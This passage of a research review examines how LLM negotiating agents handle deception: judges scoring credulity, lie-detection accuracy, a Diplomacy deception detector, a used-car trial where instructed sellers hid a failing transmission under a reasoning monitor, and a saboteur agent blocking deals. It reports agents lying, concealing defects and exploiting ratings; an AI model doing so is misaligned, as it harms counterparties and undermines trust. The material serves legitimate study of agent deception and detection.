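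The lie appears to have raised the buyer's estimate and perhaps its offer, but the seller earned nothing and gave up a profit of 3.6 by sticking to it. The buyer stayed below its own limit throughout, so believing the lie could not have led it into a losing purchase. Erdogan and colleagues do not claim that the lie caused the higher offer, since the asking prices of 45 and 34 also suggested a high cost.

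An agent can overpay without believing anything false. In 13 of 270 bargaining games between two copies of Claude Sonnet 5, one of them tried to accept a deal that would have lost it money, and the software blocked the trade. In one of these games, a buyer with a limit of 41.4 accepted a price of 55. In its private explanation, the buyer first called the price profitable, then corrected its arithmetic and concluded that it should refuse. Agents concluded that they should refuse in 11 of the 13 cases, and in the other two they wrongly described the deal as profitable. These agents knew their own limits, so the fault was a failure to act on a correct calculation. Someone who saw only the prices could easily have mistaken this failure for gullibility.

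Liang and Xu found many more such mistakes in weaker models. The least capable third of their models agreed to contracts that lost money for one side in 19.2% of negotiations, compared with 0.6% for the middle third and none for the most capable third. Sonnet 5's errors show that newer models can still make them, at least on the low reasoning setting that Erdogan and colleagues used. Checking each acceptance against the principal's limit would prevent these losses whatever their cause, but it would not help a buyer who believes a lie and overpays within its limit.

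### How far to trust the judge

The credulity scores all come from one model, and Miceli-Barone and colleagues do not report comparing its ratings with people's. Studies of similar judges give some idea of how well such models recognise deception. Most use Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement on which 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) reports a kappa of 0.815 between GPT-5.1 and the agreed labels of two people on 60 items, although the people rejected 9.3% of the model's lie labels. In *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026), GPT-4o agreed with one person on 86% of 50 responses, a kappa of 0.72.

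Human raters also disagree with each other. *Lies We Can See* (2026), which used game transcripts, reports a kappa of 0.709 for agreement between a model judge and human raters, and 0.792 for agreement among the humans. A model judge could hardly be expected to exceed the human level of agreement on messages whose intent is unclear.

These results suggest that a good model with the facts can usually tell whether a statement is deceptive. Credulity is harder to judge because the judge must work out what the listener believed, which none of these three comparisons tested.

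Adding more model judges would help only partly. In *Confidently Deceptive* (2026), the two strongest of three additional judges agreed at a kappa of 0.80, but the paper cautions that agreement between judges does not establish accuracy. Running one judge repeatedly is a weaker check, since it can make the same mistake every time. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) used nine human raters whose scores had an average correlation of 0.967. Because the raters agreed so closely, a large gap between their ratings and a judge's would point to a fault in the judge. A similar panel for bargaining transcripts would show how far the credulity scores can be trusted.

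The judge appears to have scored some of the printed transcripts incorrectly. In the banana negotiation, the seller truthfully disclosed its minimum of $1.20, then claimed a round later that it couldn't quite accept $1.40. The judge gave it 3 out of 4 for honesty. In the salt negotiation, a seller with a limit of $0.88 said that $0.95 was the lowest price that would cover its cost. The judge gave it 1, although an outright lie about the minimum should score 0. Both apparent errors favor the seller, but two cases are too few to show whether the average scores are too high.

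GPT-5.2 was both the judge and one of the five models being judged. It gave copies of itself the lowest credulity scores in both one-sided conditions, 2.25 as buyers and 2.35 as sellers. Those copies may have been the most sceptical, or the judge may have favoured reasoning that resembled its own.

Another problem is that the credulity scale's wording combines belief with generosity. An agent scores 1 if it is distrustful and "ruthlessly pursues" its own interest, and 4 if it is very trusting and helpful even at its own expense. The scale has no clear place for a buyer who believes every word a seller says but still bargains hard, or for one who doubts every word but pays generously to finish quickly.

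### Trusting words and trusting prices

In the water and rice negotiations, the model with the higher credulity score won the larger share of the surplus. Sonnet, selling water, scored 3 after it accepted the buyer's talk of meeting in the middle without probing it, yet it took 58%. Qwen, buying rice, scored only 1 and finished with 29%. It knew that the seller would accept $2.08, but it still raised its bid from $2.30 to $2.45 after the seller described $2.65 as the market rate.

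An agent can also protect itself through its prices without working out who has a reason to lie. *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (2026) describes markets in which expert sellers know better than the customer what service the customer needs. A seller who earns more on the expensive service has a reason to recommend it, so a careful customer would compare the profit on each. The customers' agents were naive in that they did not reason this way, but they limited what a dishonest expert could cost them by keeping prices low.

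A language model bargains credulously if a false claim moves its price in the liar's favour. To measure this, researchers can run the same negotiation with and without the claim, keeping the price limits and earlier offers the same. If a buyer bids $1.60 for rice when the seller gives no reason for its asking price, and $1.75 when the seller cites a false cost, the claim has raised the bid by 15 cents. Researchers would need to repeat the trial many times, because a model can answer the same message differently each time.

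A researcher can also ask the agent what it believes. *TERMS-Bench* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) replaces the second language model with a programmed counterparty whose limit, urgency and bargaining stance the researchers know. Agents report their estimates of all three as they bargain, and a program scores the estimates separately from the prices, so no model judge is needed. The counterparty's messages never change its prices, and in some versions of the test they are a poor guide to its stance.

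Zhang and colleagues then give the agent help in stages to find out where it loses money. Suppose a buyer's agent gains an average of 30 cents a bag on its own. It gains 40 cents when it is given the best estimate of the seller's limit that the evidence supports, so its own poor inference was costing it 10 cents. It gains 45 cents when it is told the true limit, so the remaining uncertainty was costing it 5. If the best possible strategy would gain 70 cents, the agent loses the other 25 by bargaining poorly even when it knows the limit. The informed agents in the grocery trials probably had this last problem, since they knew the other side's limit and still conceded too much.

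The grocery trials may also understate the harm from lies, because uninformed agents had reliable information about what was plausible. A bread buyer knew that the seller's limit was equally likely to be anywhere from $1.20 to $2.35. Only about 4% of sellers would have a limit of $2.30 or more, so the buyer had good reason to doubt a claim that high, even before considering the seller's motives. A buyer of used machinery or consulting work may have no such range and might have to rely on the seller to learn what price is normal.

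The trials left out other features of commercial bargaining. Agents kept no memory from one negotiation to the next, so lying could not damage an agent's reputation, and agents could not learn from being cheated. Every agent faced a copy of itself, so the trials give little evidence of how it would treat a person or a different model. The researchers also generated scenarios for goods costing up to $10,000 but did not use them in these trials, so it is unknown whether the agents would ask for proof when a false claim could cost thousands of dollars.

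## Whether agents can tell a lie or an evasion from the conversation

The uninformed agents in the grocery trials got good prices, but that doesn't show they noticed the lies. Researchers test lie detection more directly by giving a judge a mix of true and false statements and counting how many the judge labels correctly. Charles Bond and Bella DePaulo pooled such experiments in 2006 and found that people were right about 54% of the time, only slightly better than the 50% expected from guessing. Experience seems to help little, since *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025) reports that even police officers are not significantly better.

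Timothy Levine, a communication researcher, explains part of this with truth-default theory. Most of what people hear is honest, so they believe it without considering whether it might be false. They become suspicious only when something disrupts that habit, such as an inconsistency, a hidden goal or a warning from a third party. Levine's colleague David Markowitz, interviewed in *Can AI tell when someone's lying?* (Higley, 2025), adds that doubting everybody would take a lot of effort and strain relationships. The habit is riskier in a negotiation, where the other side often makes money if its false claims are believed.

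### Whether models presume honesty too

A judge that calls every statement true misses every lie. On an even mix of truths and lies it still scores 50%, the same as a judge that tosses a coin and catches about half the lies. Studies therefore need to report accuracy on truths and accuracy on lies separately.

Markowitz and Levine (2026), in *Theory-Guided Deception Detection*, asked four language models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek V4 Flash, to judge 700 statements. The statements came from hotel reviews, opinions about friends, court testimony, and interviews with students who denied cheating in a trivia game. Each set of instructions summarised one of seven theories of deception. For half of the judgments, the models also received passages from that theory's literature.

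Without the passages, the models were right 54.6% of the time, about as often as people. They correctly identified 62.1% of truths and 43.8% of lies. With the passages, overall accuracy was almost the same, at 54.5%. A judge that believed every statement would have done better, scoring 59%, because 416 of the 700 statements were true.

The choice of theory had a much larger effect on how readily the models accused somebody of lying:

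| Theory in the instructions | Accuracy on truths | Accuracy on lies | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth-default theory | 88.7% | 12.8% | 57.9% |
| Details and complications | 54.8% | 64.6% | 58.8% |
| Verifiability approach | 39.4% | 78.3% | 55.2% |

Under the second theory, honest accounts contain more details and more complications. Under the third, honest people offer details that somebody could check, while liars avoid them. Models working from the third theory caught six times as many lies as models working from the first, but they also called most honest people liars. A developer who tells a buyer's agent to watch for lies may similarly get more accusations without any gain in accuracy.

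The setting can also reverse the bias. Markowitz and Levine (2025) tested Gemini 1.5 Flash, now an old model, in an earlier set of twelve experiments, described in *The (in)efficacy of AI personas in deception detection experiments*. The model judged 71.7% of people talking about their friends to be truthful, but more than three-quarters of students answering questions about cheating to be lying. In one experiment, Higley reports, it was right about 85.8% of lies and 19.5% of truths. On interviews that people judge with over 70% accuracy, the model was 15.9% accurate when the proportion of liars was realistic.

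Models therefore don't all presume honesty, and the same model may presume honesty in one setting and dishonesty in another. *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026) cites research in which early models leaned heavily towards belief, judging 67% to 99% of statements true. It also cites a later comparison in which models that reason before answering judged 59.3% of statements true, compared with 71.0% for other models, though the gap was inconsistent. None of these tests involved negotiation, which could push a model towards either presumption because it resembles a friendly chat in some respects and an interrogation in others.

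### How much the wording can reveal

Models often judge statements by their style. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (Miah, Anika and colleagues, 2025) found that models treated specific detail as a sign of truth, and vagueness, hesitation and indirect answers as signs of lying. When a model cited specific detail as a reason, it was right 57% to 86% of the time, depending on the model and the material. A model using this rule would doubt an honest seller who can't remember what they paid for rice, and believe one who invents a price of $1.62 a kilo from a wholesaler across town.

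Models may also mistake plausibility for honesty. *What if Deception Cannot be Detected?* (2025) suggests this as a reason models called too many statements true, and reports that larger models were not notably more accurate. A seller's false claim to have paid $1.70 for rice is plausible if many sellers do pay that much. Even a buyer who knows the market perfectly may have no way to tell whether this seller did.

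Training on labelled examples improves lie detection. *A persistent accuracy ceiling in automated verbal deception detection* (Loconte, Festor and colleagues, 2026) combined results from 3,653 earlier computer models built to classify statements as true or false. Their average accuracy was 74.4% on an even mixture of the two. Newer methods based on language models had not improved on older ones, and researchers who scored statements by hand with structured checklists reached about 70%. Loconte and colleagues infer a ceiling of 70% to 75% for present methods. However, only about one report in eight used statements whose truth the researchers could verify, so some apparent errors may come from wrong labels. The classifiers were also about five percentage points less accurate on datasets they had not been trained on. A purchasing agent that negotiates for rice one day and software the next would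 face the same problem.

Even 75% accuracy would be of little use where lies are rare. Suppose five in every hundred messages are lies, and a detector correctly classifies 75% of both lies and truths. It will flag about four lies and 24 honest messages, so six of every seven flags will be wrong. If half of the messages were lies, only a quarter of the flags would be wrong. An agent therefore needs to know roughly how common lies are before it can decide how much to trust a flag.

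### Offers that look too good in Diplomacy

In the board game Diplomacy, seven players compete for territory on a map of Europe. They make deals in private messages, then all reveal their moves at once, and nothing forces them to keep their promises. In 2020, Denis Peskov and colleagues published messages from twelve games in which the players had marked which of their own messages contained a lie. The players marked only 842 of 17,289 messages, or 4.9%. These labels are unusually good evidence because the senders knew whether they meant to deceive.

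*Should I Trust You?* (Wongkamjan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used these games to test CTRL-D, a detector that looks for proposals that seem too good to be true. CTRL-D relies on CICERO, an agent that Meta trained to play Diplomacy at a human level. CICERO's value function estimates how well each player will do after any combination of moves.

The detector first translates a message into the moves the sender wants from the recipient and the moves the sender promises in return. It then calculates three numbers. Suppose a rice seller says, "Pay me $2.00 today and I'll bring you two bags tomorrow." The buyer needs two bags and could instead buy them at the market price of $2.00 each, which would give the buyer a gain of zero.

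1. The bait is what the recipient would gain by accepting, compared with its own plan, if the sender kept the promise. The buyer would get $4.00 worth of rice for $2.00, so the bait is $2.00.
2. The switch is how much worse the recipient would do if it accepted and the sender broke the promise. The buyer would lose $2.00 instead of gaining $2.00, so the switch is $4.00.
3. The edge is what a sender who means to break the promise would gain from the recipient's acceptance. The seller would keep the buyer's money and deliver nothing, so the edge is $2.00.

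A small neural network receives these three numbers and a numerical representation of the message's wording. It has learned from labelled messages which combinations tend to accompany lies. A large bait alone does not necessarily lead it to flag the message, since an honest partner can also make a very good offer.

None of the three numbers measures what the sender would gain by keeping its word. If the seller had to pay a wholesaler $1.00 for each bag, it would earn no profit by delivering two bags for $2.00. That is perhaps the best reason to doubt the offer, and a bargaining agent could add the sender's gain as a fourth number.

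Wongkamjan and colleagues tested the detector on 1,000 messages, of which 80 were lies. They compared it with Llama 3.1 8B, a small language model. Llama received the message, the state of the board and CICERO's prediction of the sender's moves. In one version, it decided whether the message was deceptive. In the other, it flagged a message when at least half of the promised moves differed from CICERO's prediction. Precision is the share of flagged messages that were lies, and recall is the share of lies that the detector flagged.

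| Detector | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| CTRL-D | 95.0% | 23.8% |
| Llama, direct judgment | 9.5% | 55.1% |
| Llama, comparison with predicted moves | 14.7% | 6.5% |

CTRL-D flagged 20 messages, of which 19 were lies, and missed the other 61 lies. Llama's direct judgment caught more than half of the lies but also flagged 412 honest messages. Random flagging would have had a precision of 8%, and a flag from Llama was also very weak evidence of a lie. Llama often treated a departure from CICERO's prediction as a lie, even though a Diplomacy player usually has several reasonable moves. A stronger language model might avoid that mistake, so the comparison is better evidence of the value of calculating payoffs than of the limits of current models.

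CTRL-D's one false alarm came when Germany asked Russia for a promise and gave one in return. Germany could have gained in the short term by betraying Russia, but kept its word. The detector can calculate the gain from betrayal, but it can't detect when a player values the alliance more.

The detector's precision was lower on a larger set of games in which some players were copies of CICERO. Reviewers compared promises with the moves that followed and confirmed about 73% of the detector's flags, against 28% for the second Llama method.

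Of the 61 missed lies, 41 contained no explicit proposal, so the detector had no deal to value. Lies of this kind matter a great deal in bargaining. A seller who says "I can't take less than $1.70" promises nothing, so the message has no bait and no later action by the seller will break it. The method is better suited to promises about delivery, future orders or exclusive terms. A buyer's agent would also need its own estimates of the seller's costs and alternatives, whereas in Diplomacy every player can see the whole board.

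### Questions that expose an evasion

A counterparty can also mislead without making any false statement for a detector to find. *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) examined 1,100 games of Among Us, in which hidden impostors try to avoid exposure by the other players. When the language-model agents deceived, they mostly equivocated and seldom lied outright. Equivocating gave them no consistent advantage in that game, but a seller who avoids mentioning damp rice may succeed if the buyer never asks about it.

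Suppose the buyer asks, "Has this bag been wet?" and the seller replies, "It's the best rice on the market." An agent that checks only for false statements may find nothing wrong, but one that tracks its own questions will notice that this one hasn't been answered and can ask again for a yes or a no. The seller must then admit the damp, give a definite denial that an inspection could disprove, or refuse in a way that is harder to mistake for an answer.

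More demanding questions may also make lies easier to recognise. Loconte and colleagues cite an earlier analysis in which interviews designed to make lying mentally harder led to 71% accuracy, compared with 56% for standard interviews. Markowitz and Levine note that researchers still dispute this approach, and Levine has co-written a critique of the evidence for it. Whether or not the approach works, asking about hidden facts can help an agent that judges tone poorly, because the question can produce an admission or a checkable answer.

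Language models rarely probe their counterparties, at least in the one close comparison with people. *LLM Rationalis?* (Shah, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) compared human negotiations over a house with negotiations between copies of four small OpenAI models. Active listening and probing made up 30% of the strategies people used, but less than 5% for every model. Some models also claimed to have alternatives they didn't have. GPT-o4-mini did so 7% of the time and GPT-4.1-nano 5%, compared with 3% for people.

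The lack of questions may not have hurt the models' buyers in these negotiations. Sellers running on three of the four models often revealed their minimum early, against their instructions, and two of the models typically settled at exactly $225,000. A buyer has little need to probe a seller who volunteers its limit. Not asking questions would hurt a buyer more if the seller were concealing a leaking roof. The figure also combines listening with probing, so it doesn't show how often people or models pressed a question the other side had avoided.

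If the counterparty is a language model, even questions on other subjects might help expose a lie. *How to Catch an AI Liar* (2023) describes a detector that asks a model a fixed set of unrelated yes-or-no questions after a suspected lie. A simple statistical program then predicts from the pattern of answers whether the model lied. The program was trained on GPT-3.5's lies about factual questions, but it also worked on other models and on lies told in a sales setting. It needs no access to the model's internal workings, so a buyer's agent could in principle use it during a negotiation. However, the models tested are several years old, and a seller's agent can decline to answer unrelated questions.

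### A used car with a failing transmission

In *Thinking Out Loud*, Coffey, Odoi and colleagues (2026) had agents negotiate over a car with a defect that would cost far more than anything at stake in the grocery trials. The seller was asking $12,600 for a 2016 Nissan Altima, and a standard price guide valued such cars at $10,990 to $12,540. The seller knew, but the buyer didn't, that the transmission was beginning to fail and might need a $6,000 replacement within three to six months. Subtracting that repair from the guide's values would make the car worth roughly $5,000 to $6,500.

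The sellers ran on Kimi K2.6 and two sizes of Alibaba's Qwen models. In some trials, a small monitoring model warned the buyer when it judged that the seller was concealing something. The monitor could read the seller's private reasoning, which an ordinary counterparty cannot see.

Every seller model concealed the fault. The monitor raised between 83 and 179 alerts per hundred negotiations, depending on the pair of models, and could raise several in a single negotiation. The highest figure came from the smallest seller, Qwen 2B, and may be misleading. When the researchers checked 20 alerts for each seller model, only 13 of Qwen 2B's were correct, compared with 18 for Qwen 235B and 19 for Kimi. If that rate holds for all of Qwen 2B's alerts, about 116 of the 179 were correct. The researchers didn't check the messages the monitor hadn't flagged, so the number of deceptions it missed is unknown.

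The instructions told the sellers not to reveal the diagnosis or its symptoms, so these counts don't estimate how often a seller's agent would hide a defect of its own accord. In the trials, the models complied, and buyers rarely avoided the car without help. When a mid-sized Qwen buyer faced the largest Qwen seller, it walked away from about 8% of negotiations without the monitor and 41% with it. Average prices in completed deals also fell, although many warned buyers still paid far too much. Telling the seller about the monitor raised the walk-away rate to 56%, but the number of alerts also rose slightly, from 103 to 109.

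The 8% suggests that the conversation alone gave the buyers little they could use, though some may have had doubts and bought anyway. One seller told its buyer that the car "runs perfectly with no mechanical issues", which an honest seller of a sound car could also have written.

A buyer's agent could have started with knowledge from outside the conversation. Coffey and colleagues point out that Altimas of that generation are known for transmission trouble, so the buyer has reason to ask specifically about the transmission and request a recent inspection report, even if nothing in the seller's manner seems suspicious.

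### Cues available at the table

Inconsistency is the easiest cue to check because an agent has the whole conversation. It can list each factual claim and compare it with later claims and with the other side's offers. If a seller insists that $1.70 is the minimum and then accepts $1.60, the first claim was probably false. But inconsistencies often appear too late, and careful liars avoid them. The seller in Erdogan and colleagues' example repeated its false claim about cost until the negotiation collapsed.

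Before the counterparty has written anything, the agent can consider what the other side would gain if the agent believed a claim, and how much the agent would lose if the claim were false. These incentives can't separate honest sellers from dishonest ones, because both gain when a buyer believes that their costs are high. They are more useful for deciding which claims to check. A false claim about a car's transmission could cost the buyer $6,000, so it deserves more checking than a claim about the previous owner's favourite radio station, which would cost the buyer nothing if false.

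An agent needs some knowledge of the market to recognize an implausibly generous offer. A seller who offers two bags of rice for the price of one may be clearing old stock or hoping for a regular customer. The agent can ask for the reason and propose terms that limit its loss if the seller breaks the promise, such as payment on delivery. An honest seller loses little from that change. If the seller insists on payment in advance and can't explain why, the offer becomes harder to believe.

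Unanswered questions depend most on the agent's own conduct, because the agent has to ask them first. As with the rice certificates, it matters whether the seller knows the answer. A private seller may not know what condition a transmission is in, but a dealer who has just serviced the car has less excuse for not knowing. If the buyer's agent asks that dealer for the service report, an honest dealer can send it, while a dishonest one has to refuse, change the subject or tell a lie that any mechanic could expose.

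## Why a recognised deceiver can still succeed

Noticing deception helps a principal only if it changes what the agent does next. In the used-car trials, a monitor warned buyers that the seller was hiding something, yet one pair of models still failed to walk away from about 59% of negotiations. Several experiments from 2026 measure detection and the agent's response to it separately.

In *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* (Sarker, Choudhury and colleagues, 2026), the same five agents negotiated 20 times in a row while one of them secretly tried to prevent any agreement. The honest agents usually identified the saboteur within five games, but they kept failing to reach deals that all four of them could have accepted and that the saboteur could not block alone.

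### One saboteur and four honest agents

In one game, a delivery company called SkyDrop wants permits for small freight hubs in Chicago. It negotiates with the city's transport department, a neighbourhood and digital-rights coalition, a couriers' guild and an aviation safety board. The parties have to settle five issues, such as noise controls and operating costs, each with four options, so there are 1,024 possible deals.

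Each agent has private scores for the options and a threshold, which is what it receives if no deal passes. SkyDrop's threshold is 62 points out of a possible 100. Its favourite noise option is worth 44 points and a compromise option is worth 27, so accepting the compromise and getting its favourites on everything else would give it 83. If it holds out for 100 and the talks collapse, it gets 62.

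In each round, one agent proposes a complete deal and the other four vote on it. The proposer counts as voting in favour, and a deal needs four of the five votes, so it takes two rejections to block it. The game ends without a deal after 15 failed rounds.

The aviation board is the saboteur. Its threshold for accepting a deal is above 100, so no deal can satisfy it, and it has instructions to pose as an ordinary party with its own priorities. It can reject a deal, give a reason that fits its cover, and wait for one honest agent to reject the same deal, so it hardly needs to lie about facts.

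The researchers instructed some honest agents to be pragmatic and others to be hard bargainers, who would by default reject any deal that barely beat their threshold. One set of games had two of each, and a second set had one hard bargainer and three pragmatists. In every game, between seven and ten of the possible deals met all four honest agents' thresholds. They ran 200 games under each condition.

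Before adding any trust scores, they measured how often different models reached a deal and how often agents accepted less than they would have got from no deal:

| Model | Games ending in a deal | Share of deals with an acceptance below the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, reasoning | 47.0% | 0% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning | 41.5% | 0% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, no reasoning | 66.5% | 45.9% |
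| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, reasoning | 94.5% | 0.5% |
| GPT-5.4-Mini, reasoning | 95.5% | 14.7% |
| GPT-5.4-Mini, no reasoning | 99.5% | 67.8% |

The agents' instructions stated their thresholds, so nobody had to deceive them into these bad deals. GPT-5.4-Mini without reasoning almost always defeated the saboteur, but its honest agents finished only 4.8 points above their thresholds on average, compared with 16.0 for the reasoning version. DeepSeek's agents defeated the saboteur nearly as often and almost never accepted a losing deal. The saboteur did well only against Gemini and Grok with reasoning on, and Sarker and colleagues focus on those two because they had the most room to improve.

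### Three ways to remember a counterparty

The agents carried no transcripts from one game to the next, only a private trust score for each counterpart, which ranged from 0 to 1 and started at 0.5. After each game, they read the full public record and updated these scores using one of three methods.

With the free-form method, the agent chose its own criteria and gave each counterpart a mark for the game. The new trust score was 70% of the old score plus 30% of the mark, so a mark of 0.2 would lower a score of 0.5 to 0.41. The second method used the same formula but took the mark from a checklist of five behaviours, including how often a party cast one of the two votes that sank a deal and how often its votes contradicted its stated reasons.

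The third method was the beta reputation system, which Audun Jøsang and Roslan Ismail published in 2002. The agent only counts good and bad conduct, and a program calculates the score. In its basic form, the rule is:

trust = (positive + 1) ÷ (positive + negative + 2)

A party with no record gets 1 ÷ 2 = 0.5. One positive and three negative observations give 2 ÷ 6, or 0.33.

Sarker and colleagues' version first converts each game's counts into shares, so that a game with many observations does not outweigh one with few. One positive and three negative observations become 0.25 and 0.75, which gives a trust score of 1.25 ÷ 3, or 0.42. Like the original system, this version also discounts old evidence, multiplying the earlier totals by 0.9 before adding each new game. If the next game has the same shares, the totals become 0.475 positive and 1.425 negative, and trust falls to 1.475 ÷ 3.9, or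 0.38.

Discounting lets a party recover from a bad start, but a deceiver can also build a good record and then exploit it. Under this rule, ten faultless games raise trust to 0.88. One thoroughly bad game lowers it only to 0.77, and trust falls below 0.5 only after five in a row. A seller who plans to leave the market after three more sales could therefore cheat in all three and still keep a trust score above 0.5.

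Real sellers behave this way. *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (Lei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which eBay sellers' negative feedback rose 44% before they left. In the paper's own simulated market, GPT-4o agents played both buyers and sellers. Buyers could see a seller's ratings but learned a product's true quality only after paying. The seller agents exploited weaknesses in the ratings without being told to.

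Deception fell when sellers could back a claim with a deposit, called a warrant, that went to any buyer who proved the claim false. Suppose sound rice costs a seller $1.50, damp rice costs $1.00, and buyers pay $2.00 for rice advertised as sound. A seller who passes off damp rice as sound earns $1.00, twice the honest profit. If the seller deposited 80 cents and the buyer successfully challenges the claim, the seller earns only 20 cents. The buyer's agent still has to challenge the claim, but it can do so once it has the rice.

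### How quickly the agents found the saboteur

Sarker and colleagues count the saboteur as detected when an honest agent trusts it less than every other party, which would happen by chance a quarter of the time. In the games with two hard bargainers, 82.5% to 100% of the agents' assessments met this standard by the fifth game, depending on the model and method. Over all 20 games, Gemini was most accurate with free-form judgment, at about 98%, and Grok with the checklist, at 95.5% to 97.4%. The beta system was the steadiest, staying above 89% for both models.

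However, the distrust was often mild. Under the beta system, trust in the saboteur stayed between 0.42 and 0.51, and the gap between the saboteur and the honest parties grew mainly because trust in the honest parties rose. The instructions did not count firmness or rejections alone as bad conduct, so a saboteur who kept saying no for a plausible reason left little evidence against it.

Agents using free-form judgment could rate a consistent obstructor even higher. When explaining their scores, Grok's agents gave about half the weight to consistency with stated priorities, and neither model gave obstruction more than 3.3%. Without guidance on how to use trust, Grok's agents gave the saboteur a trust score of 0.62, higher than they would have given a stranger, although they usually trusted the honest parties more. Even with guidance, Grok's hard bargainers trusted the saboteur far more than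 its pragmatists did, at 0.56 compared with 0.31. In their private notes, they often treated steady rejection as a sign of reliability.

### What the trust scores were worth

Giving agents only their trust scores did not significantly raise agreement for either model under any of the three methods. Some agents also received guidance on how to use the scores: to doubt the motives of low-scoring proposers, to count the votes they could realistically win, and to consider that waiting for a persistent blocker might be worse than settling with parties they trusted.

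With this guidance, Grok's agents reached deals in 68.5% of the games with one hard bargainer, compared with 45.5% for agents with no trust scores. This 23-percentage-point gain was the largest in the experiment, and it appeared with both free-form judgment and the beta system. The honest parties' average gain over their thresholds also rose by more than 40%.

Guidance could have helped by producing better scores or by improving how agents used them. To separate the two, Sarker and colleagues took the scores that unguided agents had formed and gave them to guided agents. The results for Grok with one hard bargainer were:

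| Trust method | Scores without guidance | Same scores with guidance | Guidance from the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beta system | 35.5% | 66.0% | 68.5% |
| Checklist | 37.0% | 65.0% | 58.0% |
| Free-form | 45.0% | 61.5% | 68.5% |

Most of the improvement came from using the same scores differently. Sarker and colleagues call the unused value the trust-agreement gap:

gap = highest agreement rate the model could reach with these scores − its actual agreement rate

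Nobody can try every possible instruction, so the highest rate is unknown. Any instruction that works better than none gives a minimum for the gap. For the beta system in this table, the minimum is 66.0 − 35.5 = 30.5 points, so better use of the same scores would have turned at least 47% of the failed games into successes.

That figure starts from a low base, since agents with no trust scores reached deals 45.5% of the time. Bare scores may have led to fewer deals, though a ten-point difference could be chance here. The gap was also much smaller in the games with two hard bargainers. It was 3.5 to 8 points for Grok, and none of those results was clearly different from zero. Guidance made no significant difference for Gemini, even though its trust scores were the most accurate.

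### The second rejection

Sarker and colleagues also read the agents' private reasoning to find out how the talks failed. With two hard bargainers, about 90% of Gemini's failed games and up to 48% of Grok's included a near miss, in which an honest agent proposed a deal that beat every honest agent's threshold, but a single hard bargainer rejected it along with the saboteur.

That hard bargainer had usually identified the saboteur, but it recognised in only 0.8% of cases that the saboteur's rejection made its own vote decisive. Some agents concluded the opposite. One reasoned in the last round that its vote didn't matter because the city and the aviation board would both reject the deal. The city accepted, but the agent joined the board in rejecting the deal, so the game ended without one.

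The agents acted on their distrust mainly when the saboteur was proposing. Counting only proposals that beat the voter's threshold, they accepted 15% to 28% of the saboteur's proposals, compared with 48% to 60% of those from honest parties. But a saboteur that wants no deal loses nothing when others refuse its proposals. Its power came from rejecting other parties' proposals, and the useful response to that was to assume it would vote no and make sure nobody else did.

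Guided proposers designed 41% to 52% of their proposals to pass without the vote of the party they distrusted, compared with 0% to 13% for proposers with no trust scores. Grok's hard bargainers also began to argue that they might as well settle because the saboteur would keep blocking. Gemini's hard bargainers set their trust scores aside in 74% to 94% of the rejections that caused a proposal to fail narrowly. One wrote that it had high trust in the proposer but that this did not oblige it to accept.

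Saboteurs of this kind are unusual in a two-party sale, where a deceptive seller normally wants a deal and is hurt by a refusal. An agent that refuses whenever it suspects deception will therefore protect its principal from that kind of seller, but it will give a saboteur the failed negotiation it wants.

### Accurate beliefs and poor trades

Agents can also fail to benefit from what they know even when nobody is deceiving them. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues, 2026), a buyer and a seller negotiated ten terms of a car sale, such as the price, delivery date, colour and warranty. The two sides placed different weights on the terms. In some trials, one or both agents received an accurate ranking of the other side's priorities. This should help, because a seller who knows that the buyer badly wants fast delivery can charge for it.

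The agents understood the rankings. Before the first offer in one trial, an informed buyer correctly wrote that the seller wanted a high price, a sedan and annual servicing. By the middle of a negotiation, more than 70% of informed buyers' stated beliefs about the seller's priorities were correct. Results for agents running on Qwen3-235B, with 0 for the walk-away point and 1 for the agent's ideal deal, were:

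| Who knew the other side's priorities | Buyer's result | Seller's result | Talks that failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.650 | 0.446 | 13% |
| Buyer | 0.666 | 0.440 | 12% |
| Seller | 0.719 | 0.402 | 22% |
| Both | 0.729 | 0.419 | 14% |

Telling the seller what the buyer wanted helped the buyer. The buyer gained 0.069, about three times the margin of statistical error. The seller lost 0.044, less than twice the margin for that figure, so the loss might be due to chance. In a repeat with the model DeepSeek-R1, the buyer gained almost the same amount, 0.070, and the seller lost less, 0.016.

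Cosentino and colleagues examined each change of offer to see why. Informed sellers moved towards what they believed the buyer wanted, but they seldom gained anything on their own priorities on those turns. For example, when the two sides wanted different car models or interiors, sellers who gave way got almost the same price as sellers who didn't. The sellers were using their beliefs about the buyer to decide what to concede. This may also help explain why better-informed agents did worse in the grocery trials.

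The researchers then required both agents to plan an exchange before every offer, naming something to concede and something to demand in return. Each plan was sensible on its own, but the two agents' plans were incompatible. In one negotiation, the buyer offered a larger down payment for a trade-in allowance of $7,000, and the seller replied by offering accessories if the allowance went back to $5,000. The deals were no more efficient, and the share of failed talks among informed agents rose from 13% to 20%.

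A similar gap appears in simpler games. In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026) trained small statistical programs to predict hidden facts, such as an opponent's card in a version of poker, from a model's internal activity just before it moved. These predictions were more accurate than the model's own answers in four of five comparisons. Playing the best response to them would have raised the model's payoff in about 95% of games.

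That figure probably overstates how much of their knowledge the models failed to use, because a program may be able to extract information from a model that the model itself cannot use. In at least one of the games, the models also had to answer with a single letter and no explanation, which left them little room to work out a move. But when Sobotka and colleagues wrote the extracted beliefs into the instructions, the models followed those beliefs more closely and still did not consistently earn more.

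*STOCKTAKE* (2026) argues that a fair measure of such a gap compares the agent with an ideal decision-maker who has seen only the same evidence. Zhang and colleagues did something similar when they gave bargaining agents help in stages.

### Shoppers that doubted a deal and bought it

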